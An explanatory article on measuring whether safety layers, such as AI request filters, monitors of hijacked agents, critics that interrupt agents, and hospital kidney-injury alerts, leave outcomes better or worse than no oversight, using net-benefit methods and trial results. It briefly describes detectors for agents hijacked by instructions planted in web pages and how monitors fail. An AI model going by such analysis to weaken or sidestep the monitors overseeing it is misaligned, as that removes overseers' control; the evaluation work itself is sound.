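# Detecting oversight that leaves outcomes worse than no oversight

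## What it means for oversight to do more harm than good

A safety layer is any component that developers or operators add to an AI system to catch or prevent bad outcomes. The term covers software that screens requests, monitors that watch AI agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser or a mail account), alerts on a doctor's screen, and people who check a machine's output before it takes effect. Developers usually judge a layer by how many attacks it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Even good results on these measures do not establish that outcomes are better with the layer than without it.

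Diagnostic tests pose the same difficulty in medicine. A test that finds cancers also leads to biopsies for healthy people, and *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) argued that the usual accuracy statistics cannot show whether such a test does more good than harm. For AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, names the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

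### What a safety layer does when it fires

Some safety layers are filters that check the text going into and out of a model. Other monitors track a user's behaviour over many exchanges, check the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or look for warning signs in the model's internal computations. A critic is a second model that reviews an agent's steps and flags any that look wrong. Human reviewers approve or override what the system proposes.

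All of these combine a detector, which sorts cases into suspicious and unsuspicious, with an intervention, which follows when the detector fires. The mildest interventions only log the case or flag it for someone to read later. Stronger ones rewrite the output, block the request, undo the agent's last step, hand the task to a person, or shut the system down. Some services use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

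The harm a false alarm does depends on the intervention it triggers, so the same detector can be harmless in one role and damaging in another. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of fraud defences, where more false alarms may be justified if they trigger a callback before a high-value transfer than if they block routine calls. The callback takes a minute, while a blocked call may never get through.

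### One outcome with the layer and one without

To claim that a layer helped, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The standard way to make this exact is the framework of potential outcomes, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out on the basis of earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a single case *u*: a request, a patient, or one run of an agent. Write Y₁(*u*) for the outcome if the layer is in place and Y₀(*u*) for the outcome if it is not. The effect of the layer on that case is the difference:

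effect on case *u* = Y₁(*u*) − Y₀(*u*)

Only one of the two outcomes happens in each case, a limit Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody learns what a person would have done with an answer that a filter blocked, or whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have returned to court. The records therefore lack Y₀, the no-intervention baseline, for exactly the cases on which the layer acts.

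Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical one estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single case. If some cases run with the layer and others without it, the mean outcomes of the two groups can be used to estimate the means of Y₁ and Y₀. Subtracting the mean of Y₀ from the mean of Y₁ gives the average effect, here called the net effect. Comparing the cases that a monitor flagged with those it let pass would be misleading because the flagged cases were riskier to begin with. Assigning cases to the two groups at random removes that difference.

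The other way assumes that conditions stay the same between trials. Holland's example is a light switch. If you flick it on and then off, it seems safe to believe you have seen both outcomes for the same room, unless the light was already flickering by itself. Software fits this assumption better than patients do, because an experimenter can save the state of an agent's run and restart it with and without an intervention. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same point can end differently even without an intervention. Comparing one restart of each kind is therefore weak evidence of the intervention's effect.

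When each outcome is either good or bad, an oversight layer can change a case in two ways. It can cause a recovery, where a case that would have failed without the intervention succeeds, or a disruption, where a case that would have succeeded fails. A layer that causes more disruptions than recoveries makes outcomes worse overall, no matter how accurate its detector is.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a single moment in an agent's run. Following earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, it defines the "intervention advantage" as the expected value of the outcome if the overseer acts now, minus the expected value if the agent carries on. An overseer can't calculate this advantage from the risk of failure alone, even if its estimate of that risk is well calibrated. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but in one the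 agent has opened the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and in the other it is about to email the wrong person, which is not. A high risk of failure is also not a reason to intervene if the overseer's only available action would leave the run just as likely to fail.

### Detection figures and the base rate

Evaluations of safety layers mostly report some combination of four numbers. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad cases on which the layer fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

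precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The formula implies that when bad cases are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because there are so many more harmless cases. This can happen even when the detection rate is high.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured how large the gap can be. They tested detectors of agents taken over by an attacker's planted instructions, for instance in a web page the agent reads. One detector caught 77% of the hijacked runs and raised an alarm on 19% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 80% of its alarms would be correct. This share, called precision, fell to 7.6% when 2% of runs were hijacked, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one.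 When 0.1% of runs were hijacked, precision was 0.4%. Yet in the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. The choice of harmless runs mattered about as much. With the hijacking rate held at 2%, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to look suspicious.

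The same detector had an AUROC of 0.879. This widely used score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on the base rate, so it stays at 0.879 whether most alarms are right or nearly all are wrong. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, can also mislead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most cases are harmless, classifying those correctly can keep accuracy high while the detector misses much of the risk. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before it classified a text raised its overall accuracy but lowered the share of bad cases it caught when the experimenters held false alarms to a very low rate.

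Precision at a realistic base rate is the best of these measures for anyone who has to answer the alarms, but it doesn't measure the net effect of oversight. All four measures count only labels and alarms. They leave out whether a correctly flagged case would have ended in harm, whether the intervention prevented that harm, and how bad a wrongful intervention is compared with a missed one.

### A million requests

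A made-up example shows how much those omissions matter. An AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Those rates would be strong for a real product. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a production safety classifier from Meta, and found it flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable cases.

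The filter in the example blocks 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through. It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is just under 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. The filter is 99.5% accurate, but one that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

If each of the 95 blocks prevented a harm, the filter made about 53 wrongful blocks for every harm it prevented (5,000 ÷ 95). It does more good than harm only if preventing one harm outweighs wrongly turning away 53 people. Most readers would accept that trade to prevent a serious crime, but not to prevent a rude limerick.

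The assumption that every correct block prevented a harm is generous, however. Some people who send harmful requests are curious, some lack the means to act, and some will find the same material elsewhere in a few minutes. If only a fifth of the correctly blocked requests would have led to harm, the filter prevented 19 harms and the other 76 correct blocks changed nothing. The number of wrongful blocks per prevented harm then rises to about 263, although every detection figure stays the same. With the rates measured for Llama-Guard-3-8B, that number would be over 1,000 even if every correct block prevented a harm. This probably overstates the problem, because test sets often contain deliberately difficult harmless cases and ordinary traffic is easier.

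### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for medical prediction models, turns this kind of reasoning into a single score. It begins with a threshold probability, *p*: the lowest probability of disease at which a patient or doctor would want to intervene. The threshold contains a judgement about relative harms. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. For that urologist, nine unnecessary biopsies are an acceptable price for one cancer found, so a missed cancer counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. With *N* cases in total, the score is:

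net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The last factor is an exchange rate that converts false alarms into the same unit as correct detections. Intervening on no one produces no true positives and no false positives, so it scores zero. A negative score therefore means that, at the chosen exchange rate, acting on the detector is worse than intervening on no one.

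In the filter example, if every correct block prevents one harm and a harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the exchange rate is 1/100 and the net benefit is 95 − 50 = 45 prevented harms per million requests. The filter is then worth as much as one that prevents 45 harms and blocks no harmless requests. If a harm is only 20 times as bad, the net benefit is 95 − 250 = −155. The table gives the net benefit at several exchange rates and under both assumptions about what the blocked requests would have led to.

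| One harm is as bad as … wrongful blocks | Every blocked harmful request would have led to harm | One in five would have |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −155 | −231 |
| 53 | about 0 | −75 |
| 100 | +45 | −31 |
| 263 | +76 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | +90 | +14 |

The right-hand column departs slightly from Vickers and Elkin's formula, which gives full credit for every true positive. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain that a treatment's effectiveness normally enters through the threshold. They imagine a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk is at least 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Similarly, the filter's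 threshold rises when its blocks prevent fewer harms. If a harm is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, the threshold is about 1% when every block of a harmful request prevents a harm, and about 4.8% when only one in five does. Net benefit is positive exactly when precision exceeds the threshold, so the filter, with a precision of 1.9%, has a positive net benefit in the first case and a negative one in the second.

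Shutting the service would also be better than filtering it if a harm is weighted heavily enough. Vickers and colleagues compare every test with "intervention for all" as well as with intervention for none, and for the filter, intervention for all means blocking every request. If each harmful request would lead to harm and one harm outweighed more than about 199,000 wrongful blocks, the 5 harmful requests that the filter misses would matter more than all the harmless ones it lets pass.

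The method requires someone to choose an exchange rate, and reasonable people hold different ones. Vickers and colleagues say an analyst can calculate the score over the whole range of those rates and see whether the verdict changes. Sometimes the verdict stays the same, and sometimes it is unfavorable to an established tool. For example, their 2016 article describes a British validation study in which the well-known Framingham score for heart disease had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used cut-off.

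A more serious limit is that net benefit is calculated from detection counts and assumes that people act on the result as their stated preferences imply. The calculation can show that an AI safety layer would be harmful even if people acted this way, but it can't show whether they do. Vickers and colleagues suggest adding "impact studies" that measure how a test affects decisions and patients. The corresponding study for a safety layer would measure outcomes with and without it.

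### Routes to a negative result

A layer can leave outcomes worse than its absence would have in at least five ways.

- It can block good cases. *Reasoning's Razor* notes that a classifier which wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries may drive people away from a service altogether, and Bengio and colleagues add that action against suspicious users can inadvertently hinder useful safety research.
- It can disrupt work in progress. An agent that was on course to succeed may abandon a sound plan after a warning, and a forced stop can leave a task half done, with some of its steps impossible to reverse.
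- It can push people towards worse alternatives. Someone whom a careful system turns away may go to a system with no safeguards, or go without advice they needed.
- It can make people less careful. Human reviewers tend to trust a machine's output more than it deserves (automation bias), and a user who believes that a filter catches every problem has less reason to look for one.
- It can consume time or money. Filters need extra computing power, and alerts need someone to read them: at a 2% hijacking rate, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which some 15 would be real.

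Of the harms oversight can do, only wrongful blocks are counted directly as false positives. Medical analysts can account for the harm of the test itself by subtracting a fixed "test harm" from the net benefit. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer with a perfect test, the harm of each scan is 1/30 of the benefit of finding a cancer. The remaining harms are harder to put into a formula. When an oversight layer makes people less careful, some of the damage occurs in cases the layer never flagged, and a study that examines only flagged cases will miss that damage.

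### Worse than what?

Holland argued that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. We therefore can't say whether an oversight layer helps until we specify what we are comparing it with, and there are several possible alternatives.

The simplest baseline is the same system handling the same kind of cases with no oversight layer. Comparing outcomes with and without the layer gives its net effect.

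Experimenters sometimes compare an oversight layer with a random or sham one, such as a rate-matched random control, which interrupts as often as the real layer but at random moments. This separates the value of the detector's judgement from the effect of being interrupted, since a pause and a second look may help whatever prompted them. Beating a random layer is much easier than beating no layer. It shows that the detector carries information, but acting on that information may still do more harm than good. In the filter example, a random filter that blocked the same number of requests would stop half of one harmful request on average, while the real filter stops 95. At an exchange rate of 20, the real filter is still worse than no filter.

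An oversight layer can also be compared with the practice it replaces rather than with no layer, and the choice of baseline can change the verdict. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of a blood marker for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a dangerous tumour. Current practice is to biopsy them all. Doctors using a new marker would biopsy 72 of them and find 22 of the 25 tumours. If a missed tumour is counted as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the new marker has a net benefit of 16.4 per 100 men, compared with zero for doing nothing and 16.7 for biopsying everyone. Adopting the marker would therefore leave patients much better off than doing nothing, but slightly worse off than current practice. An automated monitor that replaces human reviewers could likewise be better than no oversight but worse than the reviewers.

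The last baseline is withholding the system. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. If a company would have withheld a model without its filter, the filtered model should be compared with no release rather than with an unfiltered model. Harmless users whom the filter turns away then lose nothing they would have had without the release, and the main concern becomes the harm that gets past the filter. How much of that harm is new depends on what would have happened without the release. Bengio and colleagues describe the idea of "marginal risk" in the debate over models that anyone can download, meaning the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

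Whichever baseline applies, an oversight layer can be imperfect and still be better than nothing. The 5 harmful requests that the example filter misses would also have got through without it, so misses can make the net effect negative only indirectly, for instance when people become less careful because they believe the filter works. If every correct block prevents a harm and the exchange rate is 100, the filter still does more good than harm despite wrongly blocking 5,000 people, so those wrongful blocks are a reason to improve it rather than switch it off.

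A small trial that finds similar outcomes with and without a layer of oversight may also be compatible with a useful effect or a harmful one, so failing to find a benefit may not show that the layer is useless or harmful. If the true effect on outcomes is zero, the layer is worse than nothing only by the resources needed to run it, which may be very small.

Averages also raise a question of fairness. In the example, the filter blocks 5,000 users with harmless requests to protect people who will never know it protected them. Adding these harms and benefits together requires an exchange rate, and reasonable people will choose different ones. For the worst harms, the choice may hardly matter. Suppose someone thinks preventing one catastrophe outweighs 10,000 wrongful blocks. If one in a hundred of the blocked harmful requests would have led to catastrophe, the filter makes about 5,300 wrongful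 blocks for each catastrophe it prevents, and that person should keep it. If only one in a thousand would have, the figure is about 53,000, and the same person should switch it off.

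## Kidney-injury alerts in six hospitals, tested against no alert

Hospitals use computer alerts much as AI developers use monitors, to detect signs of trouble and interrupt someone to report them. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one such alert by randomly withholding it for about half of 6,030 patients. The alert follows a fixed rule and is not AI, but the trial compared how patients fared with and without it, which detection figures don't measure.

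Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and they are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record fewer than half of cases. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service had introduced alerts, assuming that doctors who notice the condition will treat it better.

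### The alert and the silent alert

The software checked each patient's blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. It issued an alert if the level rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times the lowest level of the previous seven days. Anyone with authority to order treatment saw the alert as a pop-up each time they opened the patient's chart. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis silenced it for that person for 48 hours. The pop-up had a button for recording the diagnosis and a link to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans, but it gave no advice about the particular patient.

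When someone opened an eligible patient's chart, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to the alert group (3,059 patients) or usual care (2,971). For usual-care patients it ran in shadow mode, logging a "silent" alert that no doctor saw. Both groups therefore consisted of patients the rule had flagged, and the usual-care group's outcomes were the no-intervention baseline. The software generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, between March 2018 and December 2019, or about 38 per patient.

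Nobody asked the patients for consent. The ethics boards considered the alert unlikely to affect anyone's welfare, and telling usual-care patients about their diagnosis would have worked as an alert.

### No benefit on average

The main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury worsened to a higher stage or the patient went on dialysis or died. This happened to 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. The relative risk, which is the rate with alerts divided by the rate without, was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. Alerts might therefore have cut bad outcomes by up to 7% or raised them by up to 13%. Wilson and colleagues had decided in advance that a 20% cut would justify interrupting doctors, and the interval rules out a cut that large.

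Doctors responded to the pop-ups. Within a day, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of alert patients, compared with 34.8% of the others. They also ordered slightly more urine tests and repeat creatinine tests for alert patients, and recorded the diagnosis in 70% of them, compared with 63% of the rest. They referred about 24% of patients in each group to kidney specialists. Evaluators who measured only doctors' behaviour could have reported a modest success.

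### More deaths at two hospitals

Four of the six hospitals were teaching hospitals. The other two contributed only 765 patients between them, and there the alert group did much worse than the group without alerts. The table gives the results by type of hospital. The percentages for teaching hospitals were calculated by subtracting the other two hospitals' counts from the totals.

| Outcome within 14 days | With alerts | Without alerts | Relative risk (95% interval) |
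|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, all six hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Main outcome, four teaching hospitals | 20.9% | 21.6% | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Main outcome, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12–1.98) |
| Death, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% | about 1.0 |
| Death, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

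At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group. The alert group had about 27 more deaths than it would have had at the usual-care rate. At the teaching hospitals, it had about 28 fewer, though chance could easily account for that difference. The two differences nearly cancel, so the overall death rates look identical. An outside safety board reviewed the results four times during the trial, but it did not analyze the hospitals separately, so it could not have seen the pattern.

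The relative risk can be high in one group and low in another by chance, even if the alert works the same way in both. An interaction test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were the same everywhere. The result was about 6 times in 1,000 for the main outcome and about once in 1,000 for death.

### How far to trust the finding

Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. Wilson and colleagues planned the comparison between hospitals before alerts began at either of the two where harm appeared, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to split six hospitals into two groups, so an analyst who picks one afterwards has a good chance of finding a striking contrast. Comparing all six hospitals separately gave a borderline P value of 0.05. The researchers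 also did not widen their intervals to allow for the number of comparisons they made.

Chance still doesn't explain the extra deaths well. After the researchers adjusted for differences in age, illness and other characteristics, the relative risk of death at the two hospitals fell to 1.58, but its interval (1.08 to 2.31) still excluded no effect. They also found that 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at those hospitals had died before the trial, the same rate as in the usual-care group. The difference therefore reflected unusually high mortality in the alert group rather than unusually low mortality under usual care. In an earlier trial by the same team at another hospital, 7.7% of patients died with alerts and 7.1% without, a difference well within chance, so that trial adds little evidence either way.

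On balance, the result is a good reason to distrust the alert at those two hospitals, but it is weak evidence for any rule about non-teaching hospitals. Wilson and colleagues call the subgroup analyses "hypothesis generating" and say it would be premature to blame the lack of teaching. But they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", a stronger claim than a subgroup of 765 patients can support.

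### The missing mechanism

The researchers mainly suspected fluid, because doctors gave more of it to patients in the alert group and too much can overload the heart and lungs. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Neither fluids nor signs of overload, such as low blood oxygen, appeared to explain the deaths. Drug exposure, specialist consultations and the seniority of whoever received the alert did not explain them either. With only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, however, this kind of analysis could miss a real cause.

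The researchers also considered alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Patients whose charts produced many other alerts, such as those for sepsis or drug interactions, did not account for the excess deaths. Fatigue also better explains an alert that has no effect than one that does harm, because a doctor who ignores a pop-up treats the patient much as before. Fatigue does harm when the extra pop-ups lead the doctor to overlook something else.

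The trial was poorly suited to detecting that kind of harm because the software randomised patients, not doctors. The same doctor could see pop-ups for one patient and none for the next. If the pop-ups wore doctors down, patients in both groups would have suffered, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm. Anything doctors learned from the alerts would also have helped both groups, hiding some of the benefit. Wilson and colleagues looked for signs of such learning and found that the alert's effect did not change over time.

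Three of the researchers' suggested explanations remain untested. The alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care. Larger hospitals may have had other safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught mistakes the alerts provoked. Or doctors may have felt obliged to act, perhaps for fear of being sued, when leaving the patient alone would have been better. "We don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021).

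### More specific alerts

If the alert failed because it recommended nothing in particular, a more specific one should do better. Wilson's group tested one on 5,060 patients at four hospitals. All had kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The new alert named the drug and linked to the screen where the doctor could stop it. Within a day, doctors had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group. The injury worsened, or the patient went on dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 0.92 (interval 0.83 to 1.01), so a useful benefit is possible, but the trial did not establish one.

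Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did seem to benefit (27% against 31%). The researchers had planned to examine this subgroup, which makes the result more credible than if they had chosen it afterwards. But only about a tenth of the apparent benefit came from stopping the drug, and if the finding on deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals is doubtful because it comes from a subgroup, this one is doubtful for the same reason.

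Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested a stronger alert in Nanjing. It sent general treatment advice to doctors' phones, at most three times per patient to limit alert fatigue. Care changed far more than in the American trial. Doctors started intravenous fluids for 82.6% of alert patients and 61.8% of the others, and the share of patients given anti-inflammatory painkillers within three days fell from 11% to 5%. Kidney function did not improve. In-hospital deaths (19.9% against 17.7%) and dialysis (18.8% against 15.9%) were somewhat more common with alerts, though both differences could be due to chance. In two subgroups that the researchers examined afterwards, the increase in dialysis was statistically significant.

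The Nanjing software randomised 4,536 patients but could not reliably screen out ineligible ones, and the analysis kept only 2,208, which weakens the result. Even so, the alerts probably failed to help because the extra care did little for these patients, rather than because doctors ignored the messages. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 review that pooled studies of such alerts, concluded that they probably do not reduce deaths by 10% or more. It linked them to more dialysis and, less certainly, to fewer cases that got worse.

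In lecture slides posted by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2025), Wilson lists four circumstances in which an alert cannot work: the doctor already knows about the problem, does not care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference. A better detector would not fix any of these problems.

It is still unclear which patients the alerts help and which they harm. Wilson and colleagues released their patient records as *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), so others can reanalyse them. The trial's registry entry, first posted in 2016 and reproduced by Syfrah, lists a December 2025 paper, *Heterogenous effect of automated alerts on mortality*, by Wissel and colleagues, none of whom were authors on the original trial.

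### Why accuracy would not have revealed the problem

The alert was an excellent detector by the usual measures. It used the standard diagnostic definition of acute kidney injury, so its flags would almost always match the diagnosis. Of the 6,030 patients it flagged, only 11 did not have the condition, because of laboratory errors. Its precision was therefore 99.8%, far above that of the AI detectors described earlier. By the net benefit formula, acting on such a detector looks worthwhile at any threshold below 99.8%. But the formula assumes that clinicians can do something useful for the flagged patients, and the trials cast doubt on that assumption.

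Researchers compared targeting kidney alerts by a patient's predicted risk of deteriorating with targeting them by a model of the alert's own effect. The model better identified the patients an alert would help, and predicted risk did not indicate whether it would. Among patients predicted to benefit, alerts reduced the change in creatinine by about 5%, and among the rest they increased it by about 5%. This parallels Lin and colleagues' point that an overseer cannot work out the value of intervening from the risk of failure alone. Yale has since completed a trial that sent alerts only for patients predicted to benefit by such a model, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*.

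### Why a before-and-after comparison could mislead

Most hospitals that evaluate an alert compare outcomes before and after they switch it on. Such studies tend to favour the alert. Li and colleagues counted ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, while the three earlier randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that death rates at a South American teaching hospital were lower at every stage of the injury after the hospital introduced an alert and a set of treatment recommendations. More of the later patients stayed at the mildest stage, but this design cannot show whether the alert kept them there or they were less ill to begin with.

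An alert can also change which patients a hospital counts. If it prompts doctors to record mild cases they would otherwise have missed, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if treatment doesn't improve. In Nanjing, discharge records listed kidney injury for 49.9% of patients with alerts and 27.3% of those without.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, a before-and-after comparison might have revealed the problem, since the death rate there was 8.6% before the trial. But someone would have had to examine those hospitals separately, and without a simultaneous usual-care group they could have attributed the rise to sicker patients. Wilson's medication trial, which ran during the COVID pandemic, shows how plausible that explanation would have been. The combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death was 23.1% with alerts and 25.3% among patients randomised to no alert over the same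 months. Among similar patients in earlier records it was 16.8%, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the alert look dangerous.

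## AI critics that interrupt working agents

Like the kidney alert, a critic interrupts work in progress. It reads each step an AI agent takes and intervenes when it predicts that the agent will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested three agents with and without such a critic. The critic predicted failure well, but on two of the three benchmarks it improved none of the agents, and it cut one agent's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower.

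### The critic and its two interventions

The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, which are language models. Each agent could take up to 15 steps per task, where a step was an action such as a search or a calculation. The tasks came from three benchmarks. HotPotQA (100 tasks) contains questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. GAIA (30 tasks) contains errands that require web browsing and other tools. ALFWorld (202 tasks) is a text simulation of a household, where the agent has to find, carry and use objects. In most conditions the researchers ran every task three times.

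The critic was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier HotPotQA and GAIA runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded. On tasks that were not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a step from a failed run above one from a successful run 94% of the time.

When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, it triggered one of two interventions, at most three times per task. "Rollback" undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. "Append" let the action stand but added a message that it "may lead to task failure" and a request to reconsider. The message did not indicate what might be wrong. The researchers tested four versions of the safety layer, combining each intervention with either the critic's raw scores or calibrated scores, which they had adjusted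 to bring predicted probabilities closer to observed failure rates.

### Recoveries minus disruptions

To measure the effect, Vasudev and colleagues sorted tasks by their outcomes with and without the critic. The table uses their counts for one run of Qwen-3-8B on the 100 HotPotQA tasks.

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | 35 | 7 (recoveries) | 42 |
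| Succeeds without critic | 11 (disruptions) | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The net effect is the number of recoveries minus the number of disruptions, divided by the number of tasks: (7 − 11) ÷ 100, a loss of 4 percentage points. The same sum can be written with three rates. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that turn into successes (the recovery rate), and *d* the share of successes that turn into failures (the disruption rate). Recoveries then make up *p* × *r* of all tasks and disruptions (1 − *p*) × *d*, so:

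net effect = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

For the run in the table, *p* is 0.42, *r* is 7/42 (0.167), and *d* is 11/58 (0.190). The formula gives 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04.

The net effect is positive when *p*·*r* is greater than *d* − *p*·*d*. Moving the last term to the left gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, and therefore:

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

At these rates, the critic would improve outcomes only if the agent failed on more than 53% of tasks. The agent failed on 42%.

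The critic's accuracy enters the formula only through *r* and *d*. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates that accuracy from the effect of the intervention, for models that revise their own answers. The recovery rate becomes the critic's detection rate times the share of flagged failures that the intervention repairs. The disruption rate becomes the false-alarm rate times the share of wrongly flagged successes that the intervention ruins. A perfect critic has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so it disrupts nothing, and its gain is the failure rate times the repair rate. Better prediction therefore can't add much if the intervention repairs few failures.

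Vasudev and colleagues estimated that limit for HotPotQA by counting only interventions on tasks that the agent failed without help. A perfect critic would have added 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Letting each agent finish every task twice and always keeping the better attempt would have added 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. That also requires a perfect judge, which the researchers did not have. Their critic picked the right attempt in two of the eight tasks where two Qwen attempts disagreed.

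### Results by benchmark

The table gives success rates without the critic and the range across its four versions.

| Benchmark and agent | Without critic | With critic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
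| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

The MiniMax losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are far too large to be chance. The Qwen and GLM losses are less certain, because most are smaller than the changes the researchers calculated their design could reliably detect, about 5 points on HotPotQA and 12 on GAIA. Still, 23 of the 24 comparisons on those two benchmarks were below the baseline and none was above it.

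The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen with the appended warning and raw scores. A one-sided test gave a P value of 0.014. The P values in the researchers' tables are uncorrected, and if this one is too, it is just above the 0.0125 threshold that their correction for four comparisons would require. They treat the gain as directional evidence, which seems right. They also write that no intervention did harm on ALFWorld, although three of the eight GLM and MiniMax averages were slightly below the baseline.

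The contrast between benchmarks arises partly because an agent that succeeds on 5.8% of tasks can lose at most 5.8 percentage points, however bad the critic is. But a high failure rate does not guarantee that intervening will help. In a side experiment, Qwen failed 90% of the time when writing software fixes in a single attempt, and neither intervention raised its success rate.

### The cost of an interruption

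In a control experiment on HotPotQA, rollbacks at random moments, made as often as the critic's, lowered Qwen's success rate from 57% to 49%. When the critic chose the moments, the success rate was 51%, so its timing recovered 2 of the about 8 points lost to interruption.

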